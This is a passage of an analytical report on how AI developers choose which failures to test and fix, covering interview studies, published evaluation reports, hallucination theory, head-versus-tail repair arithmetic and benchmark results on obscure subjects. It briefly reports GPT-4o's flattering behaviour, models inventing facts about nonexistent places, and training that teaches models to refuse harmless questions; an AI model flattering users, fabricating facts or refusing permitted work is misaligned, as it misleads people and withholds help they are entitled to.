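The clearest testimony about reputation comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which reports ten interviews, held in September 2025, with people at organisations that develop models. One interviewee said that companies tend to be "very focused on toxicity" because they worry about their reputation. This person thought bias and uneven performance had less to do with reputation. Another said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect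 business metrics "or if regulation forces us". But a third said that people find offensive content easier to define and measure than the other harms.

All three could be right. If they are, companies choose much of their testing to protect their reputation before any failure becomes public, by looking for whatever would look bad in a screenshot. This would leave the same gap as patching failures only after a scandal, because a plausible wrong answer about two uncommon drugs does not look bad in a screenshot.

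In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), all four at Microsoft Research, compare red teaming with the early years of social media, when platforms often learned from users' complaints and critical reporting that they needed moderators. AI red teaming, they write, has "similarly been fueled by user complaints and critical press coverage". They say the essay is not based on a particular empirical study, and they cite none for this claim. The claim is plausible, and the participant who came to the subject through Reddit fits it, but it explains why red teaming grew, not how companies choose what to test. Companies could have started testing under pressure from the press and still chosen their subjects by severity.

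Gillespie and colleagues also suggest a cause of neglect that doesn't depend on press coverage. Social media companies first relied on their own employees to judge what was harmful, and those employees often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so engineers may overlook the risk of combining two uncommon drugs if they don't know anybody who takes both.

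The three interview studies provide evidence about what testers look for, but only indirect evidence about what developers repair, because none of them compares failures that companies fixed with failures they left alone.

### What companies publish

Documents don't depend on anyone's memory. Besides their interviews, Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with model releases, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer obtained them.

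| Kind of impact | What an evaluation would cover | Share of reports with none |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with particular groups | 67.2% |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, violence, culturally offensive material | 50.0% |
| Uneven performance | Worse results for some groups or languages | 65.1% |
| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions | 58.6% |
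| Privacy | Leaks of personal or protected data | 82.8% |
| Financial costs | The cost of building and running the model | 53.8% |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of the workers involved | 91.9% |

Developers wrote most often about sensitive content. (Scores for the two cost categories are inflated, because a report could score 1 merely by naming the hardware.) Sensitive content also accounts for about half of the entries that Reuel and colleagues logged from third-party evaluations (1,388 of 2,719). Concern for reputation could explain the developers' focus, but independent researchers have no product to protect, so their similar focus suggests that ease of measurement explains a good part of the pattern. The searches may also have favoured this category, since they included broad words such as "harm".

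Bad publicity can make companies disclose less as well as test more. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies report nothing about it for fear of looking bad. Another said that the political climate had led their company to downplay bias. Meta's reports show a similar change, from detailed bias results for its early models to vague mentions for the latest one in the sample. If an evaluation is missing from the table, the developer may not have run it, or may have run it and not published the results.

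None of the seven categories covers the accuracy of advice on rare questions. The closest, uneven performance, concerns groups of people, such as speakers of a less common language, rather than uncommon subjects. The figures are better evidence of what developers like to discuss than of whether anyone checks answers on drug interactions. The sample also ends with the third quarter of 2025, so it misses OpenAI's 2026 figures on hallucinated claims by GPT-5.5 Instant, which are a much closer measure of the errors at issue.

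Companies' research papers also indicate their interests. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using a language model to read titles and abstracts, they classed 1,178 papers as work on safety and reliability and sorted these by topic. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

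They found that company research increasingly focused on work done before release, especially training models to behave as intended and testing them. Company interest in bias, which tends to appear once people use a product, had declined. Even among the papers on testing, they estimate that only 15% to 35% dealt substantively with products in use. That estimate is rough because it came from two AI models that each left a large share of the papers unclassified.

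A separate keyword search covered all the generative AI papers, whether or not they concerned safety. After the adjustment for shared authorship, nine of the companies' 1,527 papers mentioned medical settings and nine mentioned finance, compared with 53 and 36 of the universities' 3,578. These shares are all small, but the medical share was about two and a half times as large at the universities. The medical search terms included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search may have missed a paper about patients who ask a chatbot about their pills.

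Papers on hallucinations and other factual or coding errors show the opposite pattern. Companies published 24 and the universities 28, but these papers made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. Companies were evidently interested in errors but seldom studied them in the settings where errors do the most damage. General work on hallucination might still improve answers about rare drugs, as defenders of current practice would expect.

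Some of these gaps don't fit well with the idea that companies follow publicity. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. These cases got plenty of attention, yet the search found no company papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. The lawsuits are recent and research takes time, so a later count might look different. By March 2025, companies had also published the equivalent of only six papers on behavioural risks, which include sycophancy. The flattering version of GPT-4o appeared the following month, and a new count would show whether the embarrassment led to more research.

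Research papers may not show what a company has fixed, though. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to red teaming and user feedback, but their sample leaves out system cards and product announcements, where a company would normally describe such changes. A company could work hard on medical errors and publish almost nothing about them in research papers.

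### Severity as a rival explanation

Red teams also test for dangers that have not yet caused a public disaster. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would red-team their new models, and sixteen had signed by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the promise covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, autonomous systems, wider risks to society and national security. Counting complaints from chatbot users would not have produced this list.

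Severity is the obvious reason to test for catastrophic risks first. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' published policies for identifying and limiting such risks. They note that older dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that some harms from AI could be irreversible or worldwide, which would leave little chance to learn. A company that accepts this reasoning will recruit biologists for its red team before pharmacists. Errors about drug interactions may then go unexamined even without any influence from the press.

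Strauss and colleagues strongly criticize the neglect of everyday harms and explain it in a similar way. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present problems, and they do not blame the press.

OpenAI introduced its launch test for sycophancy after the complaints about GPT-4o, so publicity seems to have changed what the company tests in that case. Testing for help with weapons began without a comparable public failure, which makes it a large exception to any claim that developers' attention follows visibility.

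Biological weapons are a complicated exception. Governments and newspapers have discussed AI and biological weapons at length, so the danger is visible even if no failure has been. Developers also have a legal reason to address it. Stelling and colleagues note that California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. That law has no comparable penalty for a wrong answer about two medicines. But the criticism of patching concerns publicised failures. Publicity about a danger that experts foresee is different, because it can direct effort towards a serious risk before anyone gets hurt.

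Whether the priority is justified depends on probability as well as severity. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people, an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. Suppose it also gives 500 million medical answers a year, and one in a million leads to a death. That makes 500 deaths a year, so the everyday errors are worse. If the attack would instead kill 100 million people, its expected toll rises to 10,000 and the order reverses. These figures are invented, and small changes to them can change the ranking, so a company that ranks its risks should state its assumptions.

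Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% to 34%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which Stelling and colleagues think should combine probability with severity. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named.

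These ratings cover written commitments rather than practice, and a policy on catastrophes is unlikely to show a company's views on drug interactions. But the reason companies neglect everyday medical errors affects which remedies would work. If they neglect them because each error looks minor beside a pandemic, another newspaper investigation may lead them to remove a few answers without changing what red teams look for. An estimate of the total harm from those errors would be more likely to change that.

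## Theory: why rare cases fail and what choosing by visibility costs

Errors on rare questions might persist even at a company that made them its top priority, because some facts appear so seldom in the training text that a model has little chance of learning them. The theory behind this also helps predict when repairing one answer will improve others, which largely determines how much a company gives up by choosing its repairs based on publicity.

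### Facts that appear only once

During pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, each appearance of a fact in the text slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact's expected influence is therefore proportional to how often it appears, and that adjustments from more common material can overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a lower limit on how often a pretrained model invents facts. The derivation relies on the Good-Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next item will be new by dividing the number of items seen only once by the total. Suppose a text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are about people who each appear once. The estimated chance that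 the next such statement will be about someone new is 3/10, or 30%.

To see why, remove any one of the ten statements and ask whether the remaining nine already covered that person. They did if the statement was about Einstein or Curie, but not if it was about one of the other three. Three statements in ten were therefore news, and the next one should be news about as often. (The denominator is the number of statements, not people. Three of the five people appear once, but the estimate is 30%, not 60%.)

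Kalai and Vempala call birthdays arbitrary facts, because no rule lets anyone work out one person's birthday from other people's. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic, by contrast, can answer a sum it has never seen.

The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability make up a matching share of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could predict the text better by rescaling them.

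If 30% of birthday statements concern people who are missing from the training text, a calibrated model will produce statements about such people roughly 30% of the time. It has no evidence for any of the 365 possible dates, so it will have to guess, and 364 in 365 of those guesses will be wrong.

This first version covered only text that a model generates without a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to questions and to answers such as "I don't know". The paper uses the model to classify statements, half of them true and half random errors. A statement is classified as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proved that a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as this method misclassifies statements. For birthdays missing from the training text, the method can do no better than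 chance. If such birthdays make up 20% of the total, it will misclassify about 10% of all statements, so at least about 20% of the birthdays the model generates must be wrong.

The full result for arbitrary facts, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error

The singleton share is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data. W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. With a singleton share of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms each lower the bound by about half a percentage point, leaving a minimum error rate of 18.9%, less any calibration error. With a million examples, the third term alone lowers it by almost 12 points. The paper's short version, that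 20% singletons mean errors on at least 20% of birthdays, omits these corrections.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) is a revised version of the paper, published in *Nature*. Its supplementary proofs imply that with a million examples the Good-Turing estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value, with 99% confidence. They give no guarantee for ten examples, as in the birthday illustration. They also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the rest. Its error rate is about equal to the singleton share, so the minimum error rate for calibrated models in general can't be much higher than that share.

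### How well the assumptions fit real questions

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that its examples are drawn independently from a single source, and that users ask the same mix of questions. None of these assumptions holds for a real chatbot, but violating them mostly makes the problem worse. For example, a model can repeat errors in its training text.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more important. It fits the tenant's question about the deadline to appeal an eviction, since nobody can reliably deduce one county's deadline from another's. It fits drug interactions less well, because pharmacologists can often predict an interaction from the enzymes that break the two drugs down. A model that had learned the rules behind such predictions could be right about a pair of drugs that its training text never mentions together.

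The bound also concerns facts that are rare in the training text, not questions that users rarely ask. Few people ask for the capital of a small, distant country, but models seldom get it wrong because capitals appear often in the training text. Repetition isn't always enough, though. References to academic papers tend to appear on authors' web pages, CVs and publication lists, so the bound gives no reason to expect many errors, yet models became notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

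Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that the argument does not depend on calibration. In their terms, a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. If true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and nothing in the data indicates which unseen ones are true, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate. More training data alone can't prevent this. But their framework, like Kalai and Vempala's, defines a fact as any statement that could come from the source of the training data, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that could never appear there. Real models can also learn patterns that separate true statements from false ones, which the proof assumes is impossible for unseen statements.

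Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the most direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on facts about films. As they raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the bound because calibration error also grew with that share.

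Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucination fell by only 8% to 10%, and only when the examples were repeated at the start of training. Repeating them at the end increased hallucination.

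The 40% cut would be less useful than it sounds to someone asking about a rare fact. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the model wrote freely, and they think repetition works by steering it towards facts it is confident about. A model can't switch to those facts when a user asks about a particular person. When they asked for specific facts, the error rate stayed about the same with repetition.

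*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a developer could in principle estimate how often a calibrated model will hallucinate from the number of facts that appear only once in its training data. Outsiders rarely have the data to do this for commercial models.

### Abstaining, searching and scaling up

Kalai and Vempala think hallucination is avoidable, despite the title of the first paper. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated, because it never attempts the unfamiliar statements that make up part of real text. Post-training can move a chatbot in the same direction, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated afterward.

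Developers have a reason to limit how often models abstain, because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore an otherwise identical one that abstained when unsure. In the 2026 version of their paper, they had four leading models of the time answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The scores imply that this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of all questions but also reduced its correct answers from 49% to 42%, so the safer method would look worse on a test that measured only accuracy.

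Abstaining also leaves users without the answer they need. The tenant who gets "I don't know" still has to find the deadline, but is better off than someone who trusts the wrong date. Badhe and colleagues warn that later training often relies on small datasets weighted towards common subjects, and can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or refuse harmless ones.

Search gets around the bound in a different way. It looks up the fact when the user asks, so one good web page may be enough, however rarely the fact appeared in training. Search doesn't help if no page has the answer or the system picks a bad one, as Google's summaries did when they suggested putting glue on pizza. When the search fails, training a model to do well on accuracy tests still encourages it to guess.

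The formula doesn't include model size. Training a larger model on the same text leaves the singleton share unchanged, although the larger model may store repeated facts better and make fewer of the errors that the bound doesn't explain. More text turns some singletons into repeated facts but also adds new singletons. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the fraction that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size, because some questions have no available answer.

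This means persistent errors on rare facts are poor evidence of neglect. It also suggests why some patches would be narrow. If facts are arbitrary, correcting the appeal deadline for one county doesn't help a model get the next county's deadline right. Training a model to abstain when unsure could help with every county.

### What repairing only popular queries would achieve

Suppose a service receives a million types of query and ranks them by popularity, with each type's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most popular type then gets half as much traffic as the first, and the 100th gets 1% as much. Badhe and colleagues report that the facts in web text roughly follow this kind of pattern, but it is an assumption that queries do too.

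The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is about 7.49 for the top 1,000 types and about 14.39 for the whole million. So the top 1,000, which form the head in this example, make up a thousandth of the list but account for 52% of the traffic.

Suppose the service gets 1% of head queries wrong and 10% of tail queries. (These rates are invented; the benchmark experiments in the next section measure how accuracy varies with popularity.) In a million queries, about 520,000 head queries would produce 5,200 errors, and 480,000 tail queries would produce 48,000. A company that eliminated every head error would cut the total by about 10%. If the error rates were equal, eliminating head errors would cut the total by 52%.

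The results also depend on how queries are distributed across types. With a billion types instead of a million, the top 1,000 would account for 35% of queries. With a million types but a gentler decline in popularity, proportional to 1 divided by rank to the power 0.8, they would account for 21%, and eliminating all errors on them would remove less than 3% of total errors at the 1% and 10% error rates.

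The case against working on the head also depends on how much effort each repair takes. In the original example, the average head type produces 5.2 errors per million queries and the average tail type 0.048. If each repair fixes one type and all repairs take the same effort, a head repair removes about 108 times as many errors as a tail repair. A company that can only block queries one at a time should usually start with popular ones. If it can make a general improvement instead, cutting tail errors by 11% would do as much good as eliminating every head error.

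Popularity isn't the best guide even for repairs made one at a time. The type ranked 1,001st, with a 10% error rate, produces as many errors as the one ranked 100th. A company that knew its error rates would repair roughly the top 180 types and those ranked 1,001 to 1,800, removing about 15% of all errors with the same 1,000 repairs.

The example also overstates the benefit of fixing publicized failures, because it assumes that they involve popular queries, and the question about eating rocks was not popular. If the press reported failures on 1,000 typical tail queries and the company blocked exactly those queries, it would remove about 48 errors per million queries, or less than 0.1% of the total.

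### When the head deserves priority

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The table shows how much of the total harm, under different assumptions, a company would remove by fixing every error in the head.

| Error rate in head and tail | Average harm per error | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Equal | 52% |
| 1% and 10% | Equal | 10% |
| 1% and 10% | Five times greater in the tail | 2% |
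| 1% and 10% | Twenty times greater in the head | 68% |

With error rates of 1% in the head and 10% in the tail, the head accounts for most of the harm only if an average error there does more than about nine times as much damage as one in the tail. GPT-4o's flattery is a plausible example. Making the model less flattering also improved its behavior on both common and unusual questions.

A company could correct a great many errors about supermarket closing times and prevent very little harm. In the example, repairing a typical tail query prevents more harm than repairing a typical head query if an error on the tail query is over 108 times as harmful. A fatal drug interaction is easily that much worse than a wasted trip to the shops. Most tail queries are harmless, though, so a company should look for the dangerous subjects within the tail rather than try to repair all of it. It might, for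 instance, have pharmacists check a sample of answers on drug combinations, or connect the chatbot to a reliable database of drug interactions.

### Whether visibility misleads or informs

Companies rarely know the error rates and harms that this arithmetic requires, so they may rely on the failures they have heard about. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, studied a similar shortcut, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In experiments with 877 people, they found that examples of common things are generally easier to recall, but that other influences on memory lead to systematic mistakes.

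News coverage is a likely influence of this kind. *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and others in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. An engineer who has seen fifty screenshots of the glue answer and none of a wrong appeal deadline could similarly misjudge how common each error is.

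Public concern about a risk can also reinforce itself. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how people who know little about a risk treat public concern as evidence, repeat what they have heard and so increase the concern. Others join in because they don't want to look callous or ignorant. Officials then face demands for action that may have little to do with the size of the danger. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good, and they propose insulating civil servants more from public pressure without ignoring the public. An AI company could do something similar by using a random sample of graded answers to rank its repairs before looking at the news.

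One can reasonably object to treating public concern as a mistake whenever it departs from the expected damage. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, wrote that availability can make risks salient "whatever their actual magnitude". Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied to Sunstein's wider work on risk that decisions about which dangers to regulate also endorse some people's values over others'. Google Photos' "gorilla" label, for example, injured nobody physically and may have affected few pictures, so a ranking based only on frequency and physical harm would have missed what was wrong with it.

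The best argument for following publicity is that it provides easily gathered evidence of which faults are common. Suppose one in 100,000 people who encounter a certain failure posts about it. If a million people encounter it, somebody will almost certainly post. If only 100 do, the chance of a post is about 0.1%. Publicity would then be a very effective way to identify common failures.

But this assumes that every failure is equally likely to prompt a post. If an answer is so absurd that one person in 100 shares it, there is a 63% chance of at least one post after 100 encounters. If a wrong dose looks so plausible that only one person in ten million notices and posts, the chance is less than 10% even after a million encounters. The absurd answer is far more likely to become public, although the wrong dose reached 10,000 times as many people. Screenshots are therefore better evidence about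 faults that anyone can recognise than about faults that only an expert would spot.

A rare query can reveal a common fault. The question about rocks, for example, exposed Google's trouble with satire. To find out whether a public failure reflects a general fault, researchers would need to test variants of the query on the version of the product that was running before the repair. The fault was general if the variants failed much more often than other queries of similar rarity, and limited to one answer if they failed no more often. Tests run only after the repair could not separate the original fault from the effects of the repair.

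A random sample of real queries, graded by experts for errors and harm, would also help show whether publicity is a good guide to harm. If it is, the publicised types should account for more harm than equally common types that got no coverage. If publicity is misleading, the publicised types should be funnier, more shocking or easier to recognise, but no more harmful.

The timing of repairs is another way to test whether a company treats publicity as evidence or responds to it as pressure. Repeated coverage adds little new information, so a company that uses publicity as evidence should respond to the first credible report and pay little attention to the tenth article about the same answer. If it responds to pressure, it should act faster as the articles accumulate. Google fixed the liver test query after the Guardian's coverage and not after the charities' report, which fits the second pattern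 better, though the newspaper may have persuaded Google that the problem was more serious than it had thought.

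## Benchmark experiments: accuracy on common and rare subjects

The case for working on rare queries depends on how much more often models get them wrong than common ones. The error rates of 1% and 10% above were only illustrative. Researchers estimate the real difference with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. They group the questions by how well known each subject is and compare the models' scores on each group.

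### How researchers measure popularity

Ideally, researchers would sort questions by how often people ask them. Chatbot companies rarely share that information, so researchers use substitutes. One is the number of times people view a subject's Wikipedia page. Another is the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, a free database that stores facts in short entries such as "London, capital of, United Kingdom". Researchers can also count how often a subject appears in a model's training text, but only if the developer has published that text.

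Studies also draw the line between common and rare in different places, so a subject that is rare in one study might be common in another. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of how well models turn Wikidata entries into sentences, notes that the field has no agreed definition of a long-tail subject. It counts the best-documented 20% of subjects, which account for 80% of the statements, as common. London falls in this group, while Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, is in the long tail. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) treats a subject as unpopular if it has fewer than 20 statements. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) splits its questions in half.

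The substitutes also rank subjects differently, especially rare ones. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a model whose developers have published all 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of its training text. They ranked 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products by how often that text mentions them, and compared this ranking with one based on page views. The rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Among the 1,000 least-mentioned subjects, it averaged only 0.10.

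Some of that drop is a statistical effect. The sample combined the most-mentioned and least-mentioned subjects and left out the middle, which makes the overall ranking easy to get right. Correlations also usually shrink within a narrow range. But the correlation was 0.41 among the most-mentioned subjects, which also cover only part of the range, so these effects probably don't explain the whole drop. Page views can evidently separate London from a village church, but they are a poor guide to which of two village churches appears more often in the training text.

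None of these measures shows how often people ask chatbots about a subject. People may read about an actor on Wikipedia but ask a chatbot about a rash. The measures also apply to subjects rather than individual questions, and a question about a popular subject can be rare. A common painkiller is a very popular subject, for example, but hardly anyone asks how it interacts with one particular drug for a rare disease. A benchmark that sorts questions by subject would class that question as common.

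### Early results

The first studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models made more errors about things that appeared less often in their training text. In the same year, Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that uses page views to measure each subject's popularity, and found much lower accuracy on the less popular subjects.

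In 2024, Dahl and colleagues tested models on American federal court cases. GPT-4 invented or misstated facts in 58% of its answers and Llama 2 in 88%, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). The models made these errors less often on well-known cases, a pattern that *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) also describes. These studies established that models were less accurate on rare subjects than on common ones, but we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap they reported.

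### What recent models leave out

Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, rather than answer questions about it. They then used another model to check the lists against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that those sources support. Recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model mentioned. If the sources contain 100 facts and a model makes 30 statements, 24 of which each match a different one of those facts, its precision is 80% and its recall is 24%.

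The popularity test used 200 subjects drawn from each of three groups. For each measure, a sample of 1,000 statements per model and group was checked.

| Model | Measure | 10–19 Wikidata statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
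| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave much less of the available information about obscure subjects than about popular ones, but what it gave was almost as well supported. The sources did not support about 24% of its statements about the least popular subjects and 21% of those about the most popular. With samples of this size, this difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek's precision fell by 12 points, so precision does not hold steady in every language model. Llama's scores were low for every group.

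The wording of the request probably accounts for some of GPT-5.4's restraint. Giordano and Razniewski told models that a very popular subject might have 50 to 100 facts and a less popular one only 5 or 10, and to return an empty list if they did not know the subject. In a separate test, they varied how many facts they requested. Asking for more raised GPT-5.4's recall from about 21% to 27%, but lowered its precision from about 78% to between 71% and 73%. A user who asks a specific question about an obscure subject is also pressing the model for a fact, and may get a less reliable answer than these precision figures suggest.

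Models also sometimes answer when they shouldn't. When the researchers asked about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Gulf of Varennes", GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek for 43 and Llama for 91.

A shorter answer can be dangerous even if everything in it is true. Someone who asks a chatbot for an overview of an uncommon drug might get six correct statements and no mention of the food that makes it toxic. The answer would have perfect precision, and the missing warning would lower only its recall.

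### Statements that nobody can check

An unsupported statement may still be true. The checking model confirmed only 91.5% of statements taken from Wikipedia, so it sometimes rejected facts in its own sources. It was better at rejecting errors, accepting only 2.2% of statements that the researchers had deliberately altered. In the main experiment, which did not separate subjects by popularity, the sources contradicted 6.7% of GPT-5.4's statements and neither supported nor contradicted another 8.9%.

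*LLMpedia* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write roughly a million encyclopedia articles, starting from well-known subjects and moving outwards to the subjects those articles mentioned. In a random sample of 1,000 articles, Wikipedia covered only 567 of the subjects. For those 567, it supported 68.4% of the statements and contradicted 1.2%, and the remaining 30.5% were unverifiable. The unverifiable share rose from 4% to 43% as the subjects became more obscure.

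The actual error rate may be higher than 1.2%, because checking against Wikipedia can't show whether most of the unverifiable statements are true or many are invented. For 311 subjects that Wikipedia lacked, the researchers checked the statements against other web pages, which supported 57.6% and contradicted 0.6%, leaving 41.8% unverified. Rare subjects have fewer sources to check against, which makes errors about them harder for both researchers and users to find.

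Even the least popular subjects in *Beyond Questions* are fairly well documented, because each had to have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten Wikidata statements. A subject such as one county's rules for appealing an eviction would probably not qualify.

Giordano and Razniewski also tested nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 200 subjects chosen without regard to popularity. Most of these were probably obscure, since 62% of the benchmark's subjects fall in the least popular group. A combined score for precision and recall, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.135 to 0.443, with large dips at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Precision, the share of a model's statements that were supported, stayed between 75% and 88% and did not clearly improve, so most of the gain came from later models leaving out fewer facts. Whether errors on obscure subjects persisted therefore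 depends on whether omissions count as errors.

### Small gaps in reasoning, larger gaps in recall

On some tasks, rarity makes little difference. Toroghi and colleagues wrote 15,000 "why" questions that require both facts and common sense. One is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah as president of South Korea. An acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979. The researchers used the same patterns of reasoning in both halves of the benchmark and changed only the people, places and events.

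All five language models did slightly worse on the rarer half. The gap was 0.6 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 (67.9% against 68.5%), 0.7 for DeepSeek V3.2, 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.4 for GPT-5.1 and 4.2 for Llama 3.3. With about 7,500 questions in each half, the two smallest gaps could easily be due to chance. The low scores on the common half are more striking than the consistent drop that Toroghi and colleagues emphasise. GPT-5.1 missed about 40% of the common questions, so obscurity can explain only a small part of its errors.

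The benchmark's format may partly explain the small gap. Many questions have several acceptable answers, and a model that has learned the general rule may need only one fact about the person. It couldn't work out an appeal deadline this way. Splitting the benchmark in half also puts moderately known subjects in the "rare" group. Among the answers the grader accepted, those about rare subjects contained more invented details, which don't affect the headline score.

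Questions that ask for a single fact show a much larger gap. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models fail on such questions because they never stored the fact or because they can't retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the missing detail. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions, two in each direction, such as which club hosted Oasis's first gig and which band played its first gig at that club.

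GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25% to 33% of them without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before the answer). The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage, but often more than 25% for recall. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model could not recall directly, and helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

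These results support the defence that general improvements can fix errors nobody has reported. If a model already contains the facts, a developer can improve its recall across thousands of subjects without correcting each one. But Calderon and colleagues tested only facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training and other websites often copy. A county's appeal deadline may appear on a single court web page, so the model may never have stored it, in which case thinking for longer can't help the model recall it.

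### Whether search closes the gap

Search can supply the deadline only if it finds the right page. Many AI systems find pages with a retriever, which converts the question and each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The retriever is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers, so it can match a question to a passage that uses different words. It has been trained on fewer examples of rare names, and may confuse Pope John XIX with Pope John X.

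Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often at least one of the top ten retrieved passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. NV-Embed, a strong retriever that matches passages by meaning, succeeded on 89.9% of questions about common subjects and 55.0% of those about rare ones. BM25, an older method that matches exact words and gives extra weight to unusual ones such as rare names, did better on rare subjects (62.6%) but much worse on common ones (53.8%).

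Zhang and colleagues then retrained the retriever Contriever on 22,000 generated questions about rare subjects. They removed any facts that PopQA tests. The success rate on rare subjects rose from 52.3% to 74.5%, and the rate on common subjects rose from 80.0% to 81.3%, so the gap shrank from about 28 points to 7. This is good evidence that one general repair can help with many rare subjects, including ones not in the training examples. However, the training questions followed templates much like PopQA's, and the gain was smaller on a second benchmark (from 42.9% to 54.6%). It might be smaller still on real users' questions.

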